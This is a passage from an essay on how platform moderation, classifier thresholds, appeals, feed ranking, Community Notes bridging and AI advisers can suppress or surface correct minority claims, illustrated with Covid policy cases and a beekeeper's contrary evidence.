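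The published wording did not cover the claim that a natural virus had escaped from a laboratory, though a hurried reviewer or a classifier could easily have confused that claim with the banned one. Meta also allowed posts that only speculated or asked a question. It's unclear how many posts the company removed under this item. The Oversight Board reports 27 million removals for Covid misinformation between March 2020 and July 2022, but that total covers every claim on the list.

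Facebook's mistake was to treat an open question as settled. Lifting the ban did not mean that anyone had shown the claim to be true. The claim also fitted the company's harm test badly, because a belief about where a virus came from does not make people ill the way drinking bleach does. The belief might lead to violence, and one group told the Oversight Board that people had scapegoated Asian Americans, but a platform can forbid harassment without ruling on where a virus came from.

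When Facebook dropped the ban, it promised to stop removing the claim, but did not promise to restore the posts it had already removed or to cancel any penalties on the users who posted them.

### Airborne transmission

On 28 March 2020 the WHO (2020) tweeted "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne" and said the droplets people cough out are too heavy to hang in the air. A day later, the WHO's *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020) was more cautious, describing droplets as the main route "according to current evidence". In early July, 239 scientists backed a public appeal to recognise airborne spread.

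*Changing views of how COVID spreads* describes how the official wording changed. On 9 July 2020 the WHO accepted that it could not rule out spread by aerosols (tiny particles that linger in the air) in crowded indoor places outside hospitals. By 20 October it was telling the public that aerosols can spread the virus in such places. It first described the virus as "airborne" on 23 December 2021, almost 21 months after the tweet.

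Taken literally, Wojcicki's statement meant that a physicist's April 2020 video explaining that the virus hung in the air would have broken YouTube's rules. But there seems to be no well-documented case of YouTube or Facebook removing a post merely for calling the virus airborne. An older version of YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* banned claims about transmission that contradicted health authorities, but it gave examples such as the claims that 5G networks cause Covid and that the disease is not contagious.

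Facebook is known to have taken milder action than removal. In *Post saying new coronavirus stays in the air for 8 hours*, Putterman (2020) checked a Facebook post for PolitiFact, one of the company's fact-checking partners. The post claimed that the virus was "confirmed as airborne", stayed in the air for eight hours, and meant everyone now had to wear a mask everywhere. Putterman rated the post false, and Facebook's practice was to put a warning on such posts and show them to fewer people. The rating was defensible, since there was no such mask rule and no evidence for the eight hours. But Putterman also cited the WHO's statement to dispute the claim that the virus was airborne, which turned out to be right.

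A second partner, FactCheck.org, noted in *Posts Distort Facts on Coronavirus Air Transmission, Masks* that scientists disagreed about what "airborne" meant. Both fact-checkers quoted Linsey Marr, an engineer who studies how diseases spread through air, as saying there was not yet enough evidence about how people caught the virus. She later became one of the best-known scientists arguing that it was airborne. A careful reader in spring 2020 could not have called the question settled, which is a good reason not to enforce an answer.

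By June 2022, Meta's list of removable claims included the claim that Covid "cannot be transmitted through the air". Meta could have taken down a post that repeated, as current fact, the WHO's old tweet saying Covid was not airborne.

### The harm that moderators were trying to prevent

The platforms had good reasons to act before they were certain. In late 2019, a measles outbreak in Samoa killed more than 80 people, mostly small children. During the outbreak, Meta removed nine widely debunked vaccine hoaxes on the advice of the WHO and UNICEF. In early 2020, hundreds of Iranians died after drinking methanol, many of whom drank it because of a rumour that alcohol protected them from Covid. The Oxford Internet Institute (2020) cites a finding that 60% of people who believed 5G caused Covid symptoms got much of what they knew about the virus from YouTube, though some may have gone there because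 they already believed the 5G claim.

The Oversight Board concluded in April 2023 that removing false claims likely to contribute to imminent physical harm was justified while the emergency lasted, partly because milder measures had worked badly. Fact-checkers never reviewed the vast majority of posts in their queue. Meta's neutral labels, which linked to official information, had no detectable effect on how often people read or shared debunked claims. Demoting posts made little difference for users who followed many accounts that posted such claims. Experts also told the Board that misinformation on the platform had fallen substantially once removals began, but Meta had not released the data outsiders would need to check this.

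There is a strong case for removing a post that tells people to drink bleach, because a reader could die the same day and almost no claims of this kind turn out to be right. The case is much weaker for removing claims about where the virus came from or how far it travels. Even if the virus had not been airborne, a reader who believed it was and opened a window would have done little harm.

### Choosing what to do with a post

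| Action | What readers can still find | What is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it | Everything | Any harm the post does |
| Add neutral context | Everything | Very little |
| Label it false | The post, sometimes behind a warning screen | The author's reputation |
| Limit its reach | The post, if they look for it | Lost readers; the author may never find out |
| Remove it | Nothing | Lost readers, broken links, penalties on the account |

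A warning screen can greatly reduce how many people view a post while leaving it in place. Rosen reports that in March 2020, people who saw one did not go on to view the post 95% of the time. But the effect varies a good deal. According to the Oversight Board, 10% of Facebook users uncovered posts behind such screens in late 2022, compared with 43% of Instagram users.

In March 2020, Facebook put warnings on about 40 million posts based on about 4,000 fact-checking articles, an average of about 10,000 posts per article, using software to find copies of the content that had been checked. A single mistaken article could mislabel thousands of posts, but if the platform records which article each label came from, it can remove all those labels at once when the article is corrected.

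### How a classifier applies a rule

To build a classifier, a company writes a rule and pays people to mark thousands of example posts as breaking it or not. Training software then adjusts the classifier until its scores match those marks as closely as possible. The classifier gives each new post a score, s, between 0 and 1. If the company has tuned it well, s is roughly the chance that a trained reviewer would say the post breaks the rule, not the chance that the post is false.

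Let H be the harm that an action prevents when the post does break the rule, and L the damage it does when the post does not. Acting is worthwhile when sH is greater than (1 − s)L, so the threshold is

s > L / (H + L).

Suppose removing a post prevents 10 units of harm when it is right and does 30 units of damage when it is wrong. The platform should then remove a post only if it scores above 0.75. If a label prevents 4 units of harm when it is right and does 1 unit of damage when it is wrong, the platform should label posts that score above 0.2. A platform with both options can label a doubtful post instead of removing it or leaving it up unmarked.

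Raising a classifier's removal threshold reduces wrongful removals but lets more violations through. Suppose 10,000 posts in a million break a rule. At a threshold of 0.75, the classifier might remove 8,000 of them and miss 2,000, while also removing 2,000 posts that don't break the rule. At 0.95, it might remove 5,000 violations and miss 5,000, but wrongly remove only 250 posts.

A higher threshold protects jokes, sarcasm and badly worded questions, but not plain statements of a banned claim. In March 2021, any competent classifier would have scored a post reading "Covid-19 was made in a laboratory" close to 1. If the rule is mistaken, a more accurate classifier removes more of the posts that the rule wrongly bans.

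A company can now give a large language model the text of a rule along with a post, and ask whether the post breaks the rule and why. Staff can change the rule by editing its text, whereas a traditional classifier would need new examples and retraining. Since running a large model on every post is expensive, a cheap classifier can pick out the posts for it to review. Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it had begun to deploy more advanced AI for enforcement and was also using AI to help measure how much violating content remained.

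Language models make it much cheaper to review removed posts again. At a tenth of a cent per post, rereading 27 million removals under a corrected rule would cost $27,000. But a language model has learned the common opinion on most subjects, so it may judge a post by whether it sounds false rather than by whether it breaks the rule. A buyer can test for this with planted posts that contradict expert opinion but break no rule. Different models tend to make the same mistakes, so a second model is a poor substitute for people in checking the first one's decisions.

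### Why appeals miss most errors

Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts in a month. Users appeal 3,000 of these removals, and the platform reverses 900. The platform could announce that it reversed fewer than 1% of its removals, while a critic could point out that 30% of appeals succeeded. Neither figure is the error rate, because people choose whether to appeal.

To find the error rate, the platform has to pick removals at random and have people review them again. If they recheck 2,000 and find 100 mistakes, the rate is 5%, give or take about one percentage point, so about 5,000 of the 100,000 removals were wrong. Appeals corrected at most 900 of them, or 18%, so at least 4,100 wrongly removed posts stayed down.

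Some people never notice that their post was removed, and others think an appeal is hopeless or aren't sure enough of their claim to defend it. Ines, who knew that nine hives were weak evidence, would probably not have appealed. Companies also don't always review the appeals they receive. Meta restored 1.3 million of its 27 million Covid removals (4.8%) on appeal, but it reviewed appeals only when it had the capacity, so the true number of mistakes may be much higher.

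Meta now rechecks samples of its enforcement decisions to estimate what share were correct, as it explains in *Precision* (2025). In *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Social Media Today reported that by the third quarter of 2025 more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, but argued that a company that removes far less will naturally make fewer mistakes. Meta also said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content published, according to The Post Millennial. Even a share that small can mean many wrongly removed posts, since 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million.

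Rechecks of this kind can't find mistaken rules, because the reviewers ask only whether a post broke the rule. In March 2021 they would have marked every removal of the man-made claim as correct. To find a mistaken rule, the platform has to ask outside specialists whether the evidence settles the question. This is much less work than rechecking posts, since reviewing each of 80 claims every three months would take 320 reviews a year.

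### Building in a second look

The Oversight Board recommended that Meta reassess each of the 80 claims on its removal list on a published schedule, for example every three or six months. It also recommended that Meta consider dissenting scientific views, let the public challenge an assessment, and keep a record of changes to the list, because users could not see when a claim had been added or dropped. Meta had not asked the health authorities again whether the claims were still false.

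Two weeks after the Board published its opinion, the WHO ended the global emergency. In its June 2023 update to *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation* (2022), Meta declined to review the claims one by one because the emergency was over. It did agree to explain that "false" meant false on the best evidence available when it last evaluated the policy. That definition is sensible, but it does little good unless Meta evaluates the policy again.

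Each ban on a claim could lapse after, say, 90 days unless a named person renewed it and gave reasons, so nobody would have to remember to review it. The ban on claiming that COVID-19 was man-made would have come up for renewal on 9 May 2021, 17 days before Facebook lifted the ban. Renewing a ban on the claim that drinking bleach cures the disease would take a minute.

A platform that relies on an authority should also record which of the authority's documents each removal was based on. When a document changes, software can find every post that the platform removed or demoted because of it, check those posts again, and restore those that pass, along with their authors' standing. If the beekeepers' forum had removed posts for contradicting the handbook, the software would restore Ines's post when the new edition came out, without her having to ask. To do this, the platform has to keep removed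 posts for a time, which somewhat reduces users' privacy.

Such a recheck only helps after the authority has changed its position, so people also need to be able to publish evidence that might change it. YouTube has an exception for content that discusses the results of a specific medical study, and Meta allowed personal experiences and open questions. A classifier can easily miss these exceptions, so the random recheck should include extra posts that present data.

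Appeals should be heard by someone outside the company who has power over the rule as well as the post. In January 2021 the Oversight Board overturned the removal of a French post that called a combination of hydroxychloroquine, an anti-malarial drug, and an antibiotic a cure for Covid. Meta restored the post but kept its policy, because the WHO had advised that people who believe in a cure take fewer precautions. Meta may well have been right about the drug, but the next person to have such a post removed would have had to start a new appeal.

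If every platform follows the same authority, a mistaken claim by that authority can block correct posts on every large platform at once. *Examining how various social media platforms have responded to COVID-19 misinformation* (2021) compares the published rules of 12 platforms and finds that Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Twitter had largely consistent responses, while the others varied. Some people the Oversight Board consulted in Europe wanted more coordination, because misinformation removed from one platform easily moves to another. Coordination makes sense for the small set of claims that can kill quickly. For other claims, different rules give a correct dissenter a second chance to be heard, provided that people who can judge the claim use the more permissive platform.

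### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires several of these protections. A platform that removes or demotes a post in the EU must tell the author why, including which rule it applied and whether software made the decision. The author has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform cannot use software alone to decide the complaint. Authors can also contest demotions, which the Oversight Board had found Meta's users could not appeal. Very small companies are exempt from some of these duties.

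| Protection | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Reversible actions | Proportionate enforcement, but no preference for labels over removal |
| Expiry dates | Nothing |
| Recheck when an authority changes position | Nothing |
| Random audit | Published error indicators for automated moderation; yearly independent audits of the largest platforms' compliance |
| Outside appeal | Access to certified dispute bodies, whose decisions do not bind the platform |
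| Different rules on different platforms | Each platform sets its own rules for legal content |

The Act works well for an author who knows at the time that the platform has made a mistake, but less well when the evidence arrives later. If the six-month minimum had applied to a post that Facebook demoted on 2 April 2020 for calling the virus airborne, the author could have lost the right to complain on 2 October, 18 days before the WHO told the public that aerosol spread can occur in crowded rooms.

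### Platform changes in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Meta announced it would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States and move to Community Notes, which users write. Truth on the Market (2025) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that filters would need "much higher confidence" before they took content down, and that this was a trade-off. For less serious violations, Meta now relies more on users to report a post before the company acts. In a report on its European practices, Meta (2026) said it was still evaluating how far those practices would continue to apply.

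These changes should reduce the number of posts that Meta removes by mistake. They do not add a way to find mistaken rules, and they drop some of the people who tested claims. Putterman's article at least gave reasons and sources that a reader could dispute.

YouTube has since retired its remaining separate Covid rules. Its current *Medical misinformation policy* no longer names the WHO and uses local health authorities as its standard. This allows more variation between countries, but it also gives a government that controls its health agency more influence over what people can post. The policy still bans information about transmission that contradicts health authorities. A scientist who thinks an agency is wrong about how influenza spreads would have to rely on one of YouTube's exceptions. The company also warns that its rules may lag behind new official guidance.

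## Setting up ranking so that unpopular claims reach people who can judge them

A post that survives moderation still needs readers, and on most large platforms ranking software determines how many it gets.

### How a feed ranks posts

To turn its predictions about a user's reactions into one score, the software multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen and adds the results:

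score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Suppose the beekeepers' forum weights a like at 1, a minute of reading at 2 and a reply at 10. For one member, the software predicts a 2% chance of liking Ines's post, a 10% chance of reading it for a minute and a 0.5% chance of replying, so the post scores 0.02 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.27. A photograph of a swarm on a postbox, with chances of 20%, 15% and 2%, scores 0.70 and appears first. The software then records what the member does and adjusts its predictions. Lamerton points out in *Recommender Alignment for Lock-In* that engagement is only a proxy for what people want. The formula has no term for whether a claim deserves a test, and engagement is an even poorer proxy for that.

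Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, measured how strongly the ranked feed on X (formerly Twitter) favours popular posts. In 2023 several hundred users ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in their ranked and chronological feeds. The median post had 933 likes in the ranked feed and 40 in the chronological one. Ranking itself causes part of that gap, because highly ranked posts get more readers and so more likes. The ranked feed also showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists.

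### How a post loses its chance early

A new post has no record, so the software relies heavily on the first few reactions. Suppose the forum shows each new post to 50 members and drops it if nobody likes it. A post that 3% of members would like fails this test about 22% of the time, and a post that 1% would like fails about 61% of the time. Ines's post contradicts the handbook, so it is probably closer to the second kind. Once the forum drops it, it gets no more reactions, even if the next reader would have been an entomologist who could judge it. The doctors in Zollman's model likewise stop getting evidence about a treatment once they abandon it.

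A longer trial would fix only part of this. It would help posts that scored low through bad luck, but not posts that most people really do dislike. After 5,000 showings, the forum would have a fairly precise estimate that 1% of members like this post, and would still rank it below the swarm.

### What experiments on feeds have found

Critics argue more broadly that engagement ranking narrows what people see and hardens their views. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) supports this with a mathematical model and a controlled experiment, in which personalised ranking combined with a reward for engagement made audiences more polarised. Experiments on real platforms have found much smaller effects.

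During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts for others, and showed others less from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching off a ranked feed might not undo the influence it had already had. They randomly assigned X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Those who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became slightly more conservative on policy and current events, by about 0.12 standard deviations. Those who moved the other way did not become less conservative. Neither group changed how it felt about the opposing party.

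The asymmetry probably arose because the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept arriving after the ranking stopped. That might also explain the null results at Meta. But people who had already chosen the chronological feed may react differently from people who had kept the default.

Other researchers have rewritten the ranking instead of switching it off. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five new rankings against a control group, using a browser extension to alter Facebook, Reddit and X feeds. The experiment included 9,386 people and ran for six months around the 2024 US election. One ranking moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insults down, and another inserted stories from 95 news outlets. On average across the five rankings, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards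 the other shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. A ten-day experiment on X by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) found an effect of 2.1 points.

Stray and colleagues planned to examine ten outcomes, and only three changed. One of these was a slight decline in users' reported experience. Knowledge of the news did not improve, even among people who were shown extra news. The effect on polarisation was only just statistically significant, though all five rankings shifted it in the same direction and the extension could not change what people saw on their phones. It seems reasonable to trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

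None of these experiments measured whether a correct minority claim reached somebody able to test it. Two parties could grow to like each other more and still share the same false belief. The case that engagement ranking obstructs correction therefore rests mostly on the arithmetic of how early popularity affects a claim's reach, and the evidence on polarisation does little to strengthen or weaken it.

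### Exploration and routing

Exploration means showing some items that aren't predicted to do well, in order to learn about them. It preserves transient diversity in a feed, as a reserve for unpromising research does in a funding body's portfolio. Platforms already explore a little, because they can't learn about new posts otherwise. But they use the extra showings to estimate engagement, so they end up dropping Ines's post with more confidence. To help correct mistakes, they have to use the extra showings to find someone who can judge the claim.

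If a share q of users can judge a claim, the chance that showing it to n random users reaches at least one of them is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Who sees the claim | Share able to judge it | Showings | Chance of reaching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random users | 1 in 500 | 200 | 33% |
| Random users | 1 in 500 | 1,000 | 86% |
| A chosen group | 1 in 20 | 50 | 92% |

*The shares are invented.*

It would take about 1,280 random showings to match the 92% that 50 well-aimed ones achieve. Choosing the audience well therefore matters far more than adding showings, and it exposes far fewer people to the claim if it is false.

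Qualified readers who see a claim may not respond to it. If only one in ten does, 50 showings to the chosen group produce a response 22% of the time, and getting back to 92% takes about 510 showings. Asking readers whether they could check the claim, and paying those who do, might take fewer resources than adding 460 showings.

The platform also has to find this group without selecting for agreement. The forum could look for members who have posted hive counts, run trials or done well on test questions. It should not select members by how often they agree with the handbook, since that would favour the people least likely to doubt it. Some of the showings should go to neighbouring fields, because a feed that sent Marshall's results only to gastroenterologists would have missed Skirrow, who worked on related bacteria. For Ines, those fields might include entomologists, statisticians and beekeepers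 from districts where nobody feeds syrup. The forum should ask them whether the claim is worth testing, because asking whether they agree would again rank claims by popularity.

### How bridging works in Community Notes

Bridging means ranking content by approval from people who usually disagree with each other. The largest working example is Community Notes, which Twitter began testing as Birdwatch in January 2021. Volunteers write short notes, usually with sources, on posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate the notes, and a note appears publicly under the post only if it scores high enough.

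Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the scoring. The software codes a "helpful" rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ.

The baseline, μ, reflects how generous raters are in general, and iᵤ how generous this rater is. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's, and is large when the two match. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. The software infers viewpoints from who has agreed with whom, without being given anyone's camp. On X, these viewpoints line up closely with left and right. The fitting procedure penalises a large iₙ five times as heavily as a large viewpoint value, so it attributes approval to shared viewpoint where possible. In the 2022 version, a note appeared if iₙ was at least 0.40 and counted as unhelpful at −0.08 or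 below. Notes in between needed more ratings.

Suppose 90% of raters belong to a blue camp, with viewpoint +1, and 10% to a green camp, with viewpoint −1. The baseline is 0.3 and all raters are equally generous. If we ignore the penalties, iₙ is the average of the two camps' approval rates, minus 0.3.

| Note | Blue approval | Green approval | Approval among all raters | iₙ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
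| Pleases only the blue camp | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.2 | Needs more ratings |
| Pleases most of both camps | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.5 | Appears |
| Pleases few in either camp | 20% | 20% | 20% | −0.1 | Unhelpful |

Birdwatch's earlier rule showed notes that at least 84% of raters found helpful. It would have shown the blue camp's note and held back the one both camps liked. Under bridging, the blue camp gains nothing from outnumbering the green camp nine to one.

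### Effects, delay and coverage

Wojcik and colleagues report that in Twitter's own experiment, people who saw a note on a post were 25–34% less likely to like or repost it. In *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed 40,074 posts from 2023 and compared those that got a note with similar ones that did not. Reposts fell by 45.7% once a note appeared, but by only 11.4% over a post's whole life, which implies that about three-quarters of the reposting happened before the note appeared.

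Only 16.9% of the posts in that sample ended up with a note on display, though all of them had at least one proposed note. In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the R Street Institute think tank, Purnell (2026) found that between September 2025 and March 2026 X displayed 8.9% of the notes people wrote. For notes that got a verdict, the median wait was about six hours. Nearly 80% of the notes people wrote were still waiting for one, either because too few people had rated them or because a separate check had blocked them for having support from only one side. A post without a note has therefore usually not passed any review.

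The notes that do exist seem to be good. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Matthew Allen and colleagues examined notes on Covid vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate. A check like this cannot catch a mistake that the checkers and the raters both make.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI programs that propose Community Notes on X, though people still rate the notes. The Columbia Journalism Review reported early on that eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% of the notes that appeared each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of them, according to Indicator. In June a single program, the Community Writer, wrote 52%. X's own Community Notes team built it, and it runs on versions of the company's Grok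 model.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI writer for three months and collected 108,169 ratings of its notes and of human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all preferred the AI notes on average, by about ten percentage points among centrists and by less towards both extremes. The preference was stronger on health and conspiracy theories, which Li and Bakker attribute to the well-established sources on those subjects. An AI writer may therefore do best where a consensus already exists, and be least useful for questioning one.

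The Community Writer also predicts whether raters will approve of a note before they see it. One model predicts which posts could earn a successful note, and on the largest feed it discards about a quarter of the posts on which human writers succeeded. Grok then drafts several notes, and other models reject those that raters seem unlikely to approve, partly by comparing them with notes that recently succeeded or failed. After submission, the program checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes it predicts will fail, sometimes after only three or four ratings.

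The program saves volunteers a great deal of effort. Miller and colleagues calculate that 29% of ratings on its notes went to notes that eventually appeared, compared with 17% for the best human writers. But a correct note that contradicts common opinion will resemble past failures, and the program may discard it before anyone competent to judge it sees it. Human writers still supply some variety, since 30% of posts with a successful note had no AI proposal.

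Published comparisons provide little evidence about notes on which raters never agree. Purnell reports that 88.8% of AI notes succeeded, compared with 68.5% of human notes, but counts only notes that reached a verdict. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), which examines notes that people and AI revise together, also leaves out posts on which raters never agreed.

### A correct dissenter whom neither camp supports

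Suppose the association posts its yearly reminder to feed syrup, and Ines proposes a note reporting on her nine hives. Beekeepers' views on syrup don't divide along political lines, and 20% of both the left-wing and right-wing camps find her note helpful. Her note is in the last row of the table, with a score of −0.1. A partisan note that angered half the members would have scored higher.

Bridging corrects for the divisions that the software has learned about, which on X are mainly political. When both camps share a mistake, bridging rewards their agreement just as it would if they were right. If someone else wrote in a note on Ines's own post that the handbook recommends syrup and that nine hives prove nothing, most people in both camps would probably approve the note, and it would appear. Fortune (2025) reports that researchers have long cautioned that Community Notes works best on topics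 with broad consensus.

The scoring makes things harder for her in two other ways. A note with few ratings gets a score close to zero, so high ratings from three entomologists would not be enough. The 2022 version also ignored raters whose early ratings matched the provisional result less than 66% of the time. This rule keeps out saboteurs and careless raters, but it measures competence by agreement, so an entomologist who disagreed with that result on four notes out of ten would have lost all influence, even if she had been right about every one.

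A correct claim can also fail because one camp adopts it. If the green camp takes up Ines's cause as a protest against the association's leaders, blue raters may reject her note for that reason alone, and it will wait indefinitely for support from both sides.

Her prospects improve once the college has published its trial. A note reporting the survival of eighty hives could well persuade most people in both camps, and it would then appear under every flagged reminder to buy syrup. Bridging is therefore much better suited to the fifth step of correction, when people take up a result, than to the third, when a claim still needs someone to test it.

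Mistaken notes at least do less damage than mistaken removals. Meta's *Community Notes*, a policy page updated in September 2026, describes a similar system, running fully in the United States and under test in 16 Latin American countries. A note there does not reduce a post's reach, and the post's author can ask for different contributors to review it. But a published note's status locks after two weeks, so evidence from the college's trial, which takes all winter, could come too late to change it. A platform that locks its notes should reopen them when someone submits new evidence.

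### Choosing the settings

An exploration budget can be small if the platform shows each claim to people who can judge it. A platform with 100 million showings a day that reserves 0.1% of them has 100,000 for exploration. That covers 100 claims at 1,000 random showings each, or 2,000 claims at 50 showings each to a chosen group. If there are more claims than the budget can cover, a lottery among those that include some evidence is fairer than choosing the claims with the most likes. Each verified person should get only a limited number of entries, or one operator with thousands of fake accounts could use up the whole budget.

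Users may dislike some of this. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the two rankings that most worsened people's experience were the ones that inserted news and posts that challenged political stereotypes. The effects were small (less than 0.07 standard deviations), and total time on X went up slightly. A platform can further limit the effect on users' experience by sending untested claims mainly to people who have agreed to look at them.

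Letting users choose their own ranking is worthwhile, but it is a fairly weak means of correction. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling. However, only 24% of the users Gauthier and colleagues recruited had been using the chronological feed, and leaving the ranked feed did not undo its effect on whom people followed. Ines also gains nothing from choosing a better feed, because the entomologist's feed is the one that matters. The most useful option to add may be a feed of unresolved claims in a reader's field, which a specialist could open for ten minutes a week.

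Scientific and political claims need different rules. When a test could settle a claim, the platform should send it to people competent to judge it, regardless of how many people approve of it, and use bridging only later, to decide how to present the result. When a dispute is mainly about values, no group of experts can settle it, and bridging is a reasonable way to stop the larger camp from crowding out other views. Even then, bridging should not control the whole feed, since the early campaigners against the slave trade would have scored badly with both parties in Parliament. The platform should still show some users, chosen at random, political views that nobody yet supports.

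Many posts mix testable claims with opinions about policy. For example, a parent might write that a vaccine injured their child and that governments should stop requiring it. A drug-safety office can investigate the injury, while the requirement is a question for voters. Software that sorts posts by topic would probably file the whole post under politics, because that is where people argue about vaccines. The platform should instead check each post for testable claims and send those to people who can test them, whatever the rest of the post is about.

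## Setting up AI advisers so that users meet live alternatives

In October, before the college has run its trial, Ines asks a chatbot whether she can safely skip the autumn syrup. The handbook recommends feeding, almost every website repeats the handbook, and the only contrary evidence comes from her own nine hives. A platform can send an unpopular post to a specialist and wait, but a chatbot has to answer Ines now, and she will probably act on what it tells her.

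A minority view is a live alternative if an informed person could still hold it on the present evidence. In October, skipping the syrup is a live alternative, even though the evidence favours feeding. The claim that the measles vaccine causes autism is not one, because several very large studies looked for the effect and did not find it. A good adviser would give Ines the better-supported answer, make clear that the question is still open, and tell her what evidence would settle it.

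Current AI advisers are better at recalling accepted answers than at weighing evidence. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports on tests by UNESCO and University College London in which the best models got 88–96% of textbook-style climate questions right. The strongest models scored only 71–77% when asked whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim.

### How many different claims chatbots make

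Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured epistemic diversity in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*. A source's epistemic diversity depends on how many distinct claims about the world it gives and how evenly those claims appear. The researchers took 200 prompt templates from real conversations with ChatGPT, inserted each of 155 topics, and gave the resulting prompts to 27 models released between 2023 and 2025. The topics included nuclear weapons, free speech, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. The 1.7 million answers contained about 70 million claims.

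To extract the claims, a language model took each answer three sentences at a time and rewrote it as separate statements that make sense alone. Software then grouped the statements that meant the same thing. Statements with similar wording can have opposite meanings. For example, "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added have a similarity score of 0.94. So the software found the six earlier claims most similar to each new one, and another model checked whether the new claim and any of those six implied each other. If so, the new claim joined the earlier one's cluster. Otherwise, it started its own. The team estimated that about 14% of the claims left on their own belonged in a cluster, so the counts are somewhat too high.

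Each cluster i then has a share pᵢ of all the claims on its topic. The score, called Hill-Shannon diversity, is e raised to the power of the entropy:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four equally common claims score 4. If one claim has an 85% share and the other three have 5% each, the entropy is about 0.59 and the score is about 1.8. A source that mentions four claims but nearly always gives the same one therefore counts as offering fewer than two. Ecologists use the same measure to compare the variety of species in different places.

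| Source | Estimated score |
|---|---|
| Models answering from memory | 940 |
| Models given retrieved web pages | 1,596 |
| The top 20 pages of a Google search | 2,333 |
| The top 40 pages | 3,111 |

*Averages from a statistical model by Wright and colleagues. The search scores are probably underestimates and carry a margin of about 1,200 either way.*

GPT-5, the most diverse model, scored 2,621. It and the best models with retrieval roughly matched the 20-page search, but no model matched the 40-page one. The search was 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, which makes GPT-5 about 15.7% less diverse. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) mistakenly describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less diverse than Google.

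Newer models scored higher in three of the four families tested. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more and so repeat the same likely claims. Retrieval, in which software looks up web pages and adds them to the prompt, raised the average score by about 70%. It helped most on American and general topics, probably because the searches ran from the United States. For five of eight countries, the models' claims matched the English Wikipedia better than the local-language edition. Different models made quite different claims, so asking several may give users a wider range, although the models' errors overlap more than a buyer might hope.

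This is good evidence that people who ask chatbots will collectively hear less variety than people who read widely on the web. It's weaker evidence about any one person, since hardly anyone reads 40 pages on a topic. The score also doesn't measure truth, so a false claim raises it as much as a correct one. Omitting any one of the 2,600 claims barely changes it. In 1975, a chatbot could have scored well on ulcers by listing hundreds of facts about acid, stress and surgery without mentioning bacteria. Diversity scores are useful for comparing products, but a buyer who cares about correction also needs to check whether particular minority claims appear.

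### Existing plans and new ones

An adviser may also favour an arrangement because it already exists, which psychologists call status quo bias. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović tested for it in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026). They wrote 24 versions of policy dilemmas about animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedom and equality. They gave each version to six chatbots at every trade-off size from 1% to 100%, presenting the plan once as new and once as already existing, and collected 28,800 responses.

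In an example from ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks a chatbot about a proposal to pause wind turbines while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against the pause. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

Across all the dilemmas, the chatbots backed a plan about 70% of the time when it was already in place and 34% when it was new. A consistent adviser would back it equally often either way. Two newer models showed the same pattern, and the choice of chatbot explained only 6.2% of the variation, so switching products would do little to reduce this bias.

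The evidence that chatbots favor the status quo in everyday advice is mixed. They showed no strong sign of this bias on recipes or home heating. They were more likely to recommend an electric car to someone whose old car was electric, but that may not be bias, since such a person may already have a charger. University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that the chatbots also recommended electric cars less often than people in the user's country were already buying them. Old training text could explain this gap. If so, an adviser may favor what was normal a few years ago and slow the adoption of new results.

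A simpler bias could explain part of the gap on policy. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments in which models preferred inaction more than people did, and also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. A model with that second tendency would advise against adopting the turbine pause and against repealing it. Testers should therefore word some questions so that "yes" means keeping things as they are.

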